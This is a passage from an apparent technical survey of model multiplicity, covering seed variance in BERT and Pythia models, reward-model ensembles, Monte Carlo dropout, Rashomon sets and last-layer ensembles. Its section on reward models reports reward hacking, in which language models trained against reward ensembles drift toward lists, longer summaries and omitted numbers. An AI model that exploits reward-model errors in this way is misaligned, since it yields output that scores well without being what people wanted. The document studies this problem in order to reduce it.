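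On ordinary held-out pairs, all 100 copies were between 83.6% and 84.8% accurate. Two copies gave the same label on 93.1% of pairs, so they disagreed on 6.9%, which is less than half their error rate of about 16%. For networks trained from scratch, Jiang and colleagues found that disagreement was only slightly below the error rate. By this measure, the copies of BERT are unusually alike. All 100 were right on 6,526 of the 9,815 pairs and all were wrong on 526. Ambiguity across the whole set was still at least 28%, because even rare disagreements add up across 100 networks.

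McCoy and colleagues then used HANS, a test of sentence structure that checks for shortcuts such as assuming that the second sentence follows from the first whenever all its words occur in the first. This shortcut fails for "The nurse called the pilot" and "The pilot called the nurse". A network that always relied on it would score 0% on such pairs, and guessing would score 50%. The table gives the accuracy of the 100 copies on five kinds of sentence for which the shortcut is wrong.

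| Sentence structure | Lowest | Highest | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subject and object swapped | 0% | 66% | 19% |
| Prepositional phrase | 4% | 76% | 41% |
| Relative clause | 9% | 67% | 33% |
| Conjunction | 12% | 72% | 45% |
| Passive | 0% | 4% | 1% |

Among the unfamiliar sentences, changing the seed made a large difference only for some structures on which a shortcut gives the wrong answer, and the ordinary test scores didn't reveal these differences. Every copy scored at least 93% in the three categories where a shortcut gives the right answer, and every copy failed on passives. McCoy and colleagues think that the loss has many minima that a network like BERT is equally likely to reach, so small differences at the start determine where a run ends up. They suggest using a network with a stronger bias toward some of these solutions, or training data that covers more kinds of sentence.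 They also conjecture that the copies would vary even more if each were pretrained separately.

Juneja, Bansal and colleagues (2022), in *Linear Connectivity Reveals Generalization Strategies*, tested whether these copies of BERT share a basin, as the image networks did. For two networks with weights $\theta_1$ and $\theta_2$, the height of the barrier between them is

$$\mathrm{BH}(\theta_1, \theta_2) = \sup_{\alpha \in [0,1]} \big[ L(\alpha\theta_1 + (1-\alpha)\theta_2) - \alpha L(\theta_1) - (1-\alpha) L(\theta_2) \big]$$

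If both networks have a loss of 0.4 and the loss rises to 0.6 on the line between them, the barrier is 0.2. Juneja and colleagues measured the distance between two networks by the largest barrier on any part of the line, and used these distances to sort the networks into clusters.

The copies formed two clusters, one that did well on word-overlap sentences and one that did badly, with low barriers within each cluster and high barriers between them. Networks in the smaller cluster treated sentences as unordered sets of words, while those in the larger one were sensitive to syntax, though they used other shortcuts. The barriers were calculated from the loss on ordinary MNLI sentences, so the difference between the clusters was detectable on ordinary data, though not from accuracy. Juneja and colleagues found similar clusters for two other tasks, spotting duplicate questions and judging grammar.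 On the duplicate-question task, longer training moved some networks near the border into the larger cluster, but those near the centre of the smaller one moved further into it.

*Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity*, a 2023 follow-up, says that dividing the networks by test score is essentially equivalent to dividing them by basin. Juneja and colleagues describe a more gradual relationship, in which networks near the border behave a little like those on the other side. Either way, starting from the same pretrained network doesn't guarantee ending in the same basin. Why the image networks stayed together and the text networks split remains unexplained. The image studies also had no test comparable to HANS, so they could have missed differences of this kind.

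### Fine-tuning seeds in other models

The size of the network and the task both affect how much the fine-tuning seed matters. In *On the Variance of Neural Network Training*, Jordan fine-tuned two sizes of BERT 1,000 times each on MRPC, a paraphrase-recognition task. Test accuracy had a standard deviation of 0.80 percentage points for the smaller network and 2.24 for the larger. After correcting for the limited size of the test set, Jordan estimated the true standard deviations at 0.21 and 2.08. Most of the variation between the smaller network's runs therefore came from the limited test set, as it did for image networks trained from scratch, while some of the larger network's runs really were better than others.

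*Assessing the Macro and Micro Effects of Random Seeds* (2025) found an even wider range across language tasks. Over five seeds, the variance of accuracy was 18.22 on RTE, another test of whether one sentence follows from another, but only 0.07 on the duplicate-question task. These variances correspond to standard deviations of about 4.3 and 0.3 percentage points. The study suggests that some tasks are more stable because they have more training data or simpler boundaries between labels. No seed, including the popular choice 42, was best on every task.

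The seed can also affect safety. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) fine-tuned language models five times each on the same data with the same settings. Every run made the model more harmful, but by varying amounts. For a Llama model with one billion weights, the final harmfulness score ranged from 0.73 to 0.82. A developer who tested only one run would see that harmfulness increased but could misjudge by how much.

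There is little evidence on large models, mainly because of cost. *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* (2025), a study of cognitive biases in language models, notes that comparisons across several fine-tuning seeds are rare, and uses three seeds itself.

### Language models with separate pretraining

Measuring the effect of the pretraining seed requires repeating the pretraining, which *The MultiBERTs* (2021) did for BERT with 25 seeds. One experiment trained five models from each pretrained BERT to work out what a pronoun refers to, and measured their gender bias. The average bias scores for each pretrained BERT had a mean of 0.45 and a spread of ±0.11. If the pretraining seed had made no difference, averages of five runs would have varied by only ±0.05. Most of the variation therefore came from pretraining, and a researcher who started every run from the same pretrained network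 would have missed it.

Runs with different "pretraining seeds" can still share some of their starting weights. *Multimodal Pretraining Unmasked* (2020), a study of networks that combine images and text, pretrained each architecture ten times. The runs differed in the order of the data and the initial weights of some new layers, but the remaining layers all came from the same BERT.

In *PolyPythias*, van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues (2025) extended this work to models that generate text. They pretrained models of five sizes, from 14 million to 410 million weights, with ten seeds each. The seed determined the starting weights and how documents were packed into training batches. For each size, accuracy on multiple-choice questions was similar across seeds, except in two runs of the largest model where the loss spiked during training.

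Similar accuracy again concealed different answers. Van der Wal and colleagues measured agreement with Cohen's kappa,

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

where $p_o$ is the share of questions on which two models agree and $p_e$ the share expected by chance. At the end of training, κ between seeds was about 0.5. If chance agreement is 25%, as with four equally likely options, this means the same answer to 62.5% of questions. Agreement had been higher early in training, at about 0.7, possibly because all the models at first gave the same wrong answers. Models this small get many questions wrong, which leaves plenty of room for disagreement, so the figure may not carry over to more accurate ones.

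Van der Wal and colleagues also conclude that representations remain similar across seeds. They trained simple classifiers to predict linguistic properties, such as parts of speech, from each model's representations, and the classifiers worked about equally well for every seed. This evidence is indirect, because two models can contain the same information about grammar but arrange it differently. The study directly compared internal directions only between successive stages of the same run.

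Van der Wal and colleagues also list other collections, including ten GPT-2 runs in two sizes and ten runs of Llama 2 with seven billion weights, whose intermediate versions are not public. For larger models, researchers have to extrapolate the effect of separate pretraining.

### Reward models and shared errors

The difference between the two kinds of seed matters for reward models, which are trained on human preferences to score another model's answers. Developers train a language model to get high scores, or have it write several answers and keep the one with the highest score. Both methods can favor bad answers that the reward model mistakenly scores highly, a problem called reward hacking. An ensemble of reward models should help if its members make different mistakes.

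Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, pretrained five T5 language networks at each of three sizes and fine-tuned each network five times for each of three tasks, giving 25 reward models per size and task. The tasks were summarising Reddit posts, answering in a helpful dialogue and writing factually accurate summaries of news articles. The pretraining seed determined both the starting weights and the sample of text used for pretraining, so its effect partly reflects differences in data.

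Reward models trained on preferences need one adjustment before anyone can combine them. Training fits the probability that people prefer answer $y_2$ to $y_1$ for a prompt $x$ as

$$P(y_1 \prec y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x, y_2) - r(x, y_1)\big)$$

where $r$ is the reward and σ turns any number into a probability. Adding the same constant to both rewards changes nothing, so two models could give very different scores and still express identical preferences. Eisenstein and colleagues removed this meaningless difference with a small penalty that pulls the sum of the two rewards towards zero.

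On ordinary held-out data, all 25 models did about equally well. At the largest size, accuracy on the Reddit summaries was 71.4%, with a standard deviation of 0.8 points. Differences appeared when the models picked the best of 16 answers. The table shows how often two reward models picked the same answer, which would happen 6.25% of the time by chance.

| Weights | Summaries, same pretraining | Summaries, separate pretraining | Dialogue, same pretraining | Dialogue, separate pretraining |
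|---|---|---|---|---|
| 220 million | 69.5% | 44.7% | 62.0% | 40.6% |
| 770 million | 65.1% | 39.4% | 57.9% | 41.3% |
| 3 billion | 56.7% | 40.0% | 54.7% | 43.6% |

Separate pretraining made the reward models' choices differ more in every case. But at the largest size, even models with the same pretraining chose different answers more than 40% of the time on both tasks, so changing only the fine-tuning seed did not produce near-copies here.

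Eisenstein and colleagues then built ensembles of five. For the Reddit summaries, they selected the best of 64 outputs and had a larger reward model compare it with an output from the language model without selection. The selected output won 85.3% of the time with a single 3-billion-weight reward model, 87.3% with an ensemble that varied only the fine-tuning seed and 90.0% with separate pretraining. For dialogue, with 32 outputs, the figures were 77.9%, 80.5% and 81.6%. Fine-tuning seeds thus brought less than half of the available gain on summaries but about 70% of it on dialogue. (Ensembles that vary only a linear layer on top of one network have even more in common.)

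The larger reward model was trained on the same preference data as the others and might share their errors, so Eisenstein and colleagues repeated the comparison with PaLM 2, a language model that had not seen this data, as the judge. Ensembles again did better than single reward models, but for dialogue the two kinds of ensemble did not differ significantly when used to select among outputs.

Some errors remained even when the reward models were pretrained separately. When Eisenstein and colleagues trained a language model against the dialogue ensemble, the share of answers in list form rose to about 50%, compared with about 8% of both the preferred and the rejected answers in the preference data. Summaries of Reddit posts doubled in length and copied longer passages from the original. Training for factual accuracy instead produced short summaries that left out numbers. On that task, ensembles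 helped little, and it hardly mattered which seed varied. The individual reward models shared these errors, so averaging their scores could not remove them.

Eisenstein and colleagues suggest that optimisation pushes answers far from the training data, into regions where all the reward models extrapolate in the same wrong way. An ensemble then shows little disagreement where its scores are least reliable. They suspect that other ways of estimating uncertainty may fail for the same reason, including inference-time dropout, which needs only one training run.

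## What does dropout at inference explore?

Dropout began as a way to stop networks from fitting their training examples too closely. Each training step switches off each hidden unit (sets its output to zero) with some probability, called the dropout rate, and adjusts the weights of the remaining units. Because any of the other units may be off, each unit has to learn something useful on its own. After training, people usually switch every unit back on and shrink the weights to compensate, so the network gives one fixed output for each input.

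*Dropout as a Bayesian Approximation* (Gal and Ghahramani, 2015) proposed using dropout at inference to measure uncertainty. The user runs the same input through one trained network many times, with a new random dropout mask each time. The average of the outputs is the prediction, and their spread indicates how uncertain that prediction is.

One test used networks trained on about 200 measurements of carbon dioxide at Mauna Loa in Hawaii to predict a value far beyond the last measurement. With dropout off, the network gave a nonsensical value with no sign of uncertainty. With dropout on, the average prediction was still nonsensical, but the individual predictions varied enough to show the user that it was unreliable.

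Gal and Ghahramani also gave the procedure a theoretical basis. They argued that applying random masks approximates drawing functions from a Bayesian posterior, a probability distribution over all the functions that could explain the data. If the approximation were good, dropout would sample the alternatives the data allow with little computation.

### One set of weights, many masks

The two-unit network from earlier, $f(x) = 3\,\mathrm{ReLU}(2x) + 5\,\mathrm{ReLU}(1-x)$, has four possible masks. At $x = 0.5$, the output is 5.5 with both units on, 3 with only the first, 2.5 with only the second and 0 with neither. At a dropout rate of 0.5, the four masks are equally likely, so the mean output is 2.75 and the variance (the average squared distance from the mean) is 3.81.

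A layer of 1,000 units has $2^{1000}$ possible masks, and each gives a model that is a copy of the same trained weights with some entries set to zero. Le Folgoc, Baltatzis and colleagues (2021) point out in *Is MC Dropout Bayesian?* that the trained weights fix the position of every masked model in weight space, so the posterior that dropout produces always has many separate peaks, even when the true posterior has only one.

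They fitted a toy model with ten weights and listed all 1,024 masked versions. None matched the function that generated the data, so dropout gave the true function a probability of zero. This test is harsh, because almost any finite collection of models, including retrained networks, would fail it. The more serious problem is that the masking, rather than what the data leave open, determines where the peaks in dropout's distribution fall.

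Masks can still, in principle, make a network use different features to classify an input. Suppose a bird classifier has ten units that respond to wings and ten that respond to beaks. A mask that switches off all the wing units leaves a network that relies on beaks. But at a dropout rate of 0.2, the chance of switching off all ten wing units is $0.2^{10}$, or about one in ten million. Masks also can't add beak units if training didn't produce any.

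### Staying inside the Rashomon set

Gal and Ghahramani use the answers from every mask, including those that damage the network. Hsu and colleagues, in *Dropout-Based Rashomon Set Exploration for Efficient Predictive Multiplicity Estimation*, keep only the masked models whose loss stays within the tolerance ε. On a dataset of credit applications, they compared the variance of the predicted probabilities at the 80th percentile of applicants. With a dropout rate of 0.02, the variance was 0.00113 over all masks and 0.00001 over the models they kept. At a rate of 0.06, the figures were 0.0033 and 0.0017.

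They use two kinds of mask. Bernoulli dropout multiplies units by 0 or 1, as described above, while Gaussian dropout multiplies them by random numbers with mean 1 and variance α, which rescales units instead of removing them.

To find out how often a masked model stays in the set, Hsu and colleagues start with ridge regression, which predicts a number as a weighted sum of $d$ features. Training finds the weights $w^*$ that minimise the squared error plus λ times the sum of the squared weights. For this model, the Rashomon set is exactly an ellipsoid around $w^*$:

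$$(w - w^*)^{\top}(X^{\top}X + \lambda I)(w - w^*) \le \varepsilon$$

where $X$ is the table of training inputs and $I$ the identity matrix. If the analyst first whitens the data, which means transforming the features so that $X^{\top}X = I$, the ellipsoid becomes a ball with squared radius $\varepsilon/(1+\lambda)$.

Setting a weight to zero moves the model by the size of that weight. With dropout rate $p$, the mean squared move is therefore $p$ times the sum of the squared weights, or at most $pM$ if that sum is at most $M$. By Markov's inequality, a quantity that is never negative exceeds a threshold with a probability of at most its mean divided by the threshold. Taking the squared radius as the threshold gives

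$$\Pr(\text{masked model stays in the set}) \ge 1 - \frac{(1+\lambda)\,pM}{\varepsilon}$$

The bound guarantees 90% only if the last term is at most 0.1, so $pM$ can be at most a tenth of the squared radius. For example, if λ = 1 and ε = 2, the squared radius is 1, so with $M$ = 10 the dropout rate can be at most 0.01.

This condition is sufficient but not necessary. Suppose the model has 1,000 equally large weights whose squares add up to 10. Each dropped weight adds 0.01 to the squared distance from $w^*$, so the model leaves the set only if the mask drops more than 100 of them. At a dropout rate of 0.08, a mask drops 80 weights on average, and about 99% of masked models stay in the set, although the bound guarantees only 20%. When the bound guarantees 90%, the typical distance from $w^*$ is less than a third of the radius, so the bound gives strong guarantees only when masked models are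 typically well inside the set.

Hsu and colleagues also show that the probability approaches 1 as the number of features grows, provided the dropout rate shrinks. But if $M$ stays fixed, the mean move shrinks too, and the masked models stay in the set because they barely move from $w^*$. In their classification version, the rate must fall faster than $1/d$. The average number of dropped weights, $pd$, then goes to zero, so in the limit almost every mask drops nothing.

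Their extension to deep networks covers Gaussian dropout. For a network with $K$ tables of weights, each with squared entries adding up to at most $M$, they state that with probability at least $1 - \rho$

$$L(W_D) - L(W^*) \le \frac{M^K \lVert X \rVert^2}{\rho}\,\big((m\alpha + 1)^K - 1\big)$$

where $W^*$ and $W_D$ are the weights before and after dropout, $m$ is the width of the widest layer and $\lVert X \rVert^2$ is here the average squared length of an input. The bound grows steeply with depth, and the noise has to shrink as layers get wider.

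The bound is too loose to be informative for the networks in the experiments. Those networks had two tables of weights, with up to 1,000 units and α up to 0.6, so the last factor reaches about 361,000, while the loss (the Brier score) can't exceed 2. One step of the proof also fails in general, because it assumes that the squared error rises by no more than the squared change in the output. If the correct answer is 0 and the output moves from 1 to 2, the squared error rises by 3, but the squared change is only 1. The support for dropout in neural networks therefore comes from experiments. In practice, a user can check the loss of each masked model.

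### Small tables and larger image networks

Hsu and colleagues tested dropout on six small tabular datasets, three from finance and three from medicine, using networks with one hidden layer of 1,000 units. At equal loss, dropout mostly showed more multiplicity than retraining. On the bank-marketing and mammography data, ambiguity among retrained networks was close to zero, while dropout models disagreed noticeably. (Adversarial weight perturbation, which searches for conflicting predictions on purpose, found even more but took over 1,000 times as long as dropout.)

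Dropout was also 29 to 306 times faster per model than retraining, not counting the time to train the reference model. On the income data, retraining a network took 19 seconds and masking one took 0.06 seconds. The table shows the share of models within a loss tolerance of 0.004, or 0.008 for the contraception data.

| Dataset | Passes through the data per retrained network | Retrained networks in the set | Gaussian dropout models in the set | Speed-up |
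|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 20–55 | 81% | 87% | 306× |
| Bank marketing | 1–9 | 25% | 88% | 35× |
| Credit approval | 35–60 | 3% | 72% | 268× |
| Dermatology | 1–9 | 2% | 79% | 29× |
| Mammography | 11–19 | 38% | 69% | 130× |
| Contraception | 11–19 | 96% | 69% | 78× |

The reference models trained for 100 passes, so every retrained network had much less training than the model that set the standard. Hsu and colleagues varied the length of training because a new seed gives no direct control over the final loss. But the shorter training puts retraining at a disadvantage. Some networks presumably missed the tolerance because their training stopped too early, and those that met it may have had too little time to become different from one another. The image networks of Mehrer and colleagues became more different with longer training.

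The sets also differed in size, which affects ambiguity. On the credit data, the retrained set had only about 16 of the 600 networks (3%), whereas dropout produced 100 models for each of 21 noise levels. The near-zero ambiguity on the mammography data is suspicious. The reference model was wrong on about 21% of test cases, so the retrained networks must have made almost the same mistakes, unlike the image networks of Jiang and colleagues. A table with five features may leave less room for different solutions, but short training could also explain the result.

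The ranking reversed when Hsu and colleagues compared the two methods on images, using the convolutional networks VGG16 on CIFAR-10 and ResNet50 on CIFAR-100 (Appendix E.3). Retraining found more diverse models in both cases, though dropout was 118 times faster on CIFAR-10 and about 3,000 times faster on CIFAR-100. They attribute the greater diversity to the many local minima of large networks, which retraining can reach, while dropout can search only near the trained model.

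Measurements by Fort and colleagues support this explanation. They drew dropout samples around trained CIFAR-10 networks and plotted their predictions on the same kind of two-dimensional map they had used for separate runs. The samples stayed close to the run they came from and never overlapped with another run. At a given accuracy, retrained networks disagreed with the original network more than dropout samples did, and the gap widened with harder tasks and more powerful networks, up to ResNet50 on ImageNet. The survey *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* (2026) likewise concludes that methods which approximate a single peak of the posterior underestimate the uncertainty that comes from qualitatively different solutions.

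Hsu and colleagues' experiment with logistic regression also fits, since that model has no separate local minima and the weights from dropout and from retraining largely overlapped on the income data. The depth of the image networks probably also contributed to the reversal. In a separate test on the income data, the same amount of dropout raised the loss more in deeper networks. On CIFAR, Hsu and colleagues used dropout rates of at most 0.008 and 0.002, compared with up to 0.2 on the tabular data, so the masks changed much less of each network.

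However, the comparison was also much fairer than on the tabular data, because the CIFAR-10 reference model trained for 7 passes and the retrained networks for 4 to 9. The reference models were also weak, with test accuracies of 81.6% and 59.5%, so retrained networks could disagree on many inputs. Nobody has repeated the tabular comparison with fully trained networks, so it is unclear how much of the reversal comes from the size of the networks and how much from the design of the experiment.

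### Dropout around several retrained networks

As a remedy, Hsu and colleagues suggest retraining a few networks and applying dropout to each. They tested this on CIFAR-10 with 100 models in each test, drawn from one network or split among two, four or five. For each image, they measured the gap between the highest and lowest probability that the models assigned. They report that the gap reached 0.5 for about 20% of images with one network and about 50% with five. The extra variety came from retraining, since the total number of models stayed the same. They did not report results for the five networks without dropout, so we can't tell how much dropout added.

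Another of their experiments suggests that dropout estimates describe the neighbourhood of one network rather than the whole Rashomon set. They applied the same dropout rate to five networks with similar performance but different starting weights, and got different estimates of multiplicity. Two reference models with the same loss define the same Rashomon set, so these differences must come largely from which network dropout is applied to. Hsu and colleagues recommend deploying the network with the lowest estimate, but a low estimate may only mean that dropout finds fewer alternatives around that network.

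Dropout can nevertheless expose considerable disagreement. When Hsu and colleagues applied it to YOLOv3, a network that locates people in photographs, the resulting models had nearly the same average precision but disagreed on 30% to 50% of samples. The researchers didn't retrain the detector for comparison because of the compute required. *Model Stealing Through the Lens of Model Multiplicity* (2026) recommends dropout for sampling the Rashomon set of multilayer perceptrons (plain fully connected networks) because it takes little compute. All these comparisons are of labels, probabilities or detected boxes, so they don't show whether the models rely on different features.

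### Gaps in the data

If training data cover two separate regions, many functions can fit both and still differ between them. A good sample of these functions should therefore disagree more in the gap than near the data. *On the Expressiveness of Approximate Inference in Bayesian Neural Networks* (Foong, Burt and colleagues, 2019) proved that dropout cannot produce this pattern in a ReLU network with one hidden layer, unless it also drops inputs.

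The proof is short. Because the incoming weights stay fixed, only the outgoing weights $w_i$ vary between masks, and they vary independently. With $a_i(x)$ as the input to unit $i$ and $b$ as the output bias, the variance of the output is

$$\mathrm{Var}[f(x)] = \sum_i \mathrm{Var}[w_i]\,\mathrm{ReLU}(a_i(x))^2 + \mathrm{Var}[b]$$

Each squared ReLU is zero up to some point and then curves upward, so it is convex, and so is the sum. The variance on a straight line between two inputs therefore can't exceed the larger of its values at the two ends. In the two-unit network above, it is 6.25 at $x = 0$ and 9 at $x = 1$, but only 3.81 halfway between them. If the training data lay at 0 and 1, the masks would agree more halfway between the training points than at them. Better training can't remove this bound on the variance, because the formula holds for any weights.

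Foong and colleagues confirmed that an accurate Bayesian calculation gives higher uncertainty in the gap, so the problem is dropout, not the network. They also proved that with two hidden layers, dropout can in principle produce any continuous average and any continuous variance, provided it isn't applied to the inputs. But ordinary training didn't find such solutions, and even in deeper networks the spread between clusters of data was often about ten times too small. When they started from weights that already gave the right spread, further training removed it, which suggests that the training objective is partly responsible.

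Using dropout to choose which examples to label can work worse than choosing them at random. Foong and colleagues tested this on a dataset of 11,934 naval measurements, always adding the example with the highest variance. After 50 choices, a network with one hidden layer had a test error of 0.69, compared with 0.22 for random choice. With three hidden layers, dropout did slightly better than random choice, with an error of 0.38 compared with 0.43. An accurate Bayesian method cut the error from 0.15 to 0.04 in the same setting.

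Farquhar, Smith and Gal (2020) are more optimistic about simple approximations. In *Liberty or Depth*, they argue that treating every weight as independent in a deep network can give much the same range of functions as a more complex method in a shallower one. This approximation is not dropout, however. Foong and colleagues also reply that the approximation was judged partly by accuracy on benchmarks such as ImageNet, not by how closely its predictions match an exact calculation.

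In *Unreliable Monte Carlo Dropout Uncertainty Estimation*, Djupskås, Riemer-Sørensen and Stasik (2025) report similar results to Foong and colleagues. They trained networks with two hidden layers on synthetic curves with a gap in the data. The spread of the dropout predictions stayed almost constant across the gap, while two Bayesian methods became less certain there. Pooling dropout predictions from several seeds brought the spread closer to the Bayesian result, because retrained networks differed most where data were scarce. The tests cover only small regression problems, and Djupskås and colleagues call for more experiments before anyone rejects Monte Carlo dropout.

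## How far can changing only the last layer go?

With dropout, a user learns only after masking a network whether the result is still a good model. Changing only the last layer is easier to control. Let $\varphi(x)$ be the features that a network computes from an input $x$. If all the earlier layers stay frozen, the scores for the labels are

$$W\varphi(x) + b$$

and finding good values for the weights $W$ and the constants $b$ is ordinary logistic regression. The loss is then a convex function of these values, which means that it has the shape of a single bowl. Going downhill leads to the same lowest loss from any starting point, which isn't true in general when every layer can change. The computer also has to calculate $\varphi(x)$ only once per input, so each additional model costs very little.

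The formula also implies that two photographs with the same features get the same scores as each other, whatever the last layer's weights are. New weights can make a feature count for more or less, but they can't recover information that the earlier layers have discarded.

### An ellipsoid of good last layers

In *Rashomon Sets for Prototypical-Part Networks*, Donnelly and colleagues use convexity to describe all the good last layers of one network. To classify an image, their networks first use a convolutional backbone to turn it into a grid of feature vectors, one for each region. The next layer compares these vectors with a list of prototypes, which are feature vectors from regions of training images, such as the head of a particular bird. For each prototype, it records the similarity of the best-matching region. The last layer scores each class by a weighted sum of these similarities.

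Donnelly and colleagues freeze the backbone and the prototypes, then look for every last layer whose training loss is at most θ. They first find the best last-layer weights $w^*$ and approximate the loss around them with a second-order Taylor expansion. This normally has a slope term and a curvature term, but the slope is zero at the minimum, so only the curvature remains:

$$\ell(w) \approx \ell(w^*) + \tfrac{1}{2}(w - w^*)^{\top} H (w - w^*)$$

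Here $H$ is the table of second derivatives, which determines how fast the loss rises in each direction. The condition that the loss is at most θ then becomes

$$(w - w^*)^{\top} H (w - w^*) \le 2\,(\theta - \ell(w^*))$$

This is an ellipsoid centred on $w^*$ that extends furthest in the directions where the loss rises most slowly. In most of the experiments, θ was 10% above the lowest loss.

To sample a model, they pick a random direction $d$ and a random number κ between 0 and 1, and move from $w^*$ along $d$ by

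$$\tau = \sqrt{\frac{2\kappa\,(\theta - \ell(w^*))}{d^{\top} H d}}$$

so κ is the share of the permitted extra loss that the new model uses up. A random direction usually has some steep component, so the samples will seldom reach the far ends of a long, thin ellipsoid, where the weights differ most from $w^*$.

A user who dislikes a prototype can ask for models that give it no weight. The last layers that give it zero weight form a plane. If this plane cuts the ellipsoid, the intersection is a smaller ellipsoid, so the user can remove more prototypes in the same way. If the plane misses the ellipsoid, every last layer within the tolerance uses the prototype, and the program reports this.

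Suppose two prototypes both show a striped wing, so they respond to much the same photographs. The best weights are (1, 1), the lowest loss is 0.50 and θ is 0.55, so the right-hand side of the condition is 0.1. Let $H$ have 0.2 on its diagonal and 0.16 elsewhere. Changing only the first weight to zero makes the left-hand side 0.2, so the model is outside the ellipsoid. If the second weight also rises to 1.8, the left-hand side is 0.072, so the model stays inside the ellipsoid. Something similar happened in a real network when Donnelly and colleagues removed one of its prototypes for the least auklet, a seabird. The weight of another prototype for the same species rose from 5.0 to 9.0.

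Users can also require a minimum weight for a prototype they like. This cuts off part of the ellipsoid and leaves a shape that is harder to work with, so the method applies these requirements after it has finished all the removals.

For 200 classes with ten prototypes each, a full last layer has 400,000 weights and $H$ has 160 billion entries. To save memory, the main version of the method lets each prototype count only towards its own class, which leaves 2,000 weights and 4 million entries in $H$. This restriction excludes models that treat a prototype of one species as evidence against another.

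### Removing prototypes in practice

Donnelly and colleagues tested the method on photographs of birds, cars and dogs, with six backbones for each dataset. Computing the ellipsoid for a trained network took less than 20 minutes in all 18 cases. They then removed up to 100 randomly chosen prototypes, one after another. Test accuracy stayed the same or rose slightly, and each removal took at most a few seconds. They report that deleting a prototype and refitting the remaining last-layer weights also preserved accuracy but took far longer.

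In a user study, a network was trained on photographs of 100 bird species with coloured squares added, a different colour for each species, and it relied partly on the squares. Each of 31 participants then removed the prototypes that seemed to show squares, 81 on average. The computation took 2.1 minutes per person, compared with 94 minutes for an earlier method that retrains the network. Accuracy fell by 0.5 percentage points, compared with 6.4 points when the removed prototypes' weights were set to zero without adjusting the others.

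The method could not remove every unwanted prototype from a network for classifying skin lesions without losing accuracy. Ten of the network's 21 prototypes either looked at skin outside the lesion or duplicated another prototype. The researchers removed nine of them, and accuracy rose from 70.4% to 71.0%. The program identified the tenth as necessary, and accuracy fell to 57.9% when the researchers removed it anyway.

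They worked around this by adding 25 prototypes taken from random regions of the training images. Nine of these focused on the background, so they removed those nine and all ten original targets. The resulting network had 27 prototypes and the same accuracy as the original. The added prototypes gave the last layer more inputs, but the same frozen backbone computed them, so they could represent only features it already detected.

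These experiments show that one set of features can support many accurate last layers, some of which do not use an unwanted cue. They provide less evidence about how differently the models behave, because they measure diversity by changes in the weights, not by disagreement between predictions. The tolerance also applies to an approximation of the training loss rather than the loss itself, so a user would still have to check each chosen model on held-out data.

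### Several last layers on the same features

Because the last layer's training loss is convex, a new random seed changes only where training starts, so separately trained last layers should end up nearly the same. Gillis, Spadon and colleagues (2026) confirmed this in *Covariance Last-Layer Ensembles*, using a small convolutional network that sorts images into five of the CIFAR-10 classes. They froze the network and trained several last layers, or heads, on its features. Heads with different random starting weights ended up almost parallel in weight space.

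Adding a penalty that pushes the heads' weights apart made the weight vectors nearly perpendicular, but the predictions still hardly differed. The variance of the predicted probabilities was 0.00005 across heads and 0.0221 across separately trained networks, so the probabilities typically varied by less than one percentage point between heads and by about 15 points between networks. Presumably the weights differed mostly in directions in which the features barely vary, so this had almost no effect on the output.

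Gillis and colleagues got much more variety, a variance of 0.0093, without losing accuracy by giving each head a small extra layer and penalising correlations between the heads' activations. The extra layer alone did not help. The frozen features therefore allowed more variety than ordinary training of the heads had produced, though still less than half the variance of separate networks.

Adding more heads is cheap, but it doesn't solve the problem if they all compute nearly the same function. *Last-layer committee machines for uncertainty estimations of benthic imagery* (2025) uses 100 heads to classify pictures of the seafloor, and the heads differ only in their random starting weights. An alternative is to let the network branch earlier, so that each member has several layers of its own. *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* describes the choice of branching point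 as a trade-off between the number of weights and diversity, with last-layer ensembles at one extreme. (Feng and colleagues include an ensemble with separate output heads among the methods they compare with their own.)

Other methods treat the last layer as random. *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?* (Ovadia, Nado and colleagues, 2019) compared two of them with methods that also vary earlier layers. One applied dropout only to the features entering the last layer. The other, variational inference, learned a probability distribution for each last-layer weight and drew from it. The paper tested how the methods perform on unfamiliar inputs by using 80 distorted versions of each test set, for example with blur or noise. The table gives the median result over these versions. The Brier score is the squared error of the predicted probabilities, and the calibration error is the average gap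 between a network's confidence and its accuracy. Lower is better for both.

| Method | CIFAR-10, Brier score | CIFAR-10, calibration error | ImageNet, Brier score | ImageNet, calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One network | 0.425 | 0.127 | 0.733 | 0.102 |
| Last-layer dropout | 0.416 | 0.136 | 0.723 | 0.071 |
| Last-layer variational inference | 0.431 | 0.135 | 0.766 | 0.106 |
| Dropout throughout | 0.349 | 0.034 | 0.754 | 0.043 |
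| Ten retrained networks | 0.299 | 0.037 | 0.667 | 0.032 |

Ovadia and colleagues write that both last-layer methods did worse than a single network on distorted images. But in their figures, last-layer dropout has a slightly better Brier score than the single network on both datasets, and on ImageNet it also beats full dropout by that measure. Neither last-layer method performs nearly as well as the retrained networks.

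These scores measure the quality of the uncertainty estimates, so they are only indirect evidence of diversity. Better evidence comes from drawing more samples, which improved full dropout but had little effect on the last-layer methods. If each new sample gave a substantially different function, averaging more of them should have changed the predictions.

### Reward models with separate heads

Last-layer ensembles suit reward models because storing several large language models takes a lot of memory. In *Improving Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Efficient Reward Model Ensemble*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2024) compared three ensemble designs, each with three members and based on a Llama model with seven billion weights. The first trains three separate reward models. The second uses one shared language model with three linear heads. The third also shares the language model,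 but gives each member its own head and its own LoRA adapter, a small set of trainable weights that modifies the shared model's layers. The researchers added the adapters because they expected full sharing to limit diversity.

They had each ensemble pick the best of 50, 100 or 200 answers, and GPT-4 judged the chosen answers. All three designs beat a single reward model, but the separate models and the LoRA ensemble did best. They also used each of the two ensembles that need fewer resources, LoRA and linear, to train a language model, and scored it on questions with a follow-up. The LoRA version averaged 4.35 and the linear version 4.20, with uncertainties of 0.12 and 0.10, so the difference could be chance. The designs also used the training data differently. The LoRA ensemble was trained on human preferences only in a final stage, after the shared model had learned from a noisier dataset,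 and this could account for part of any advantage.

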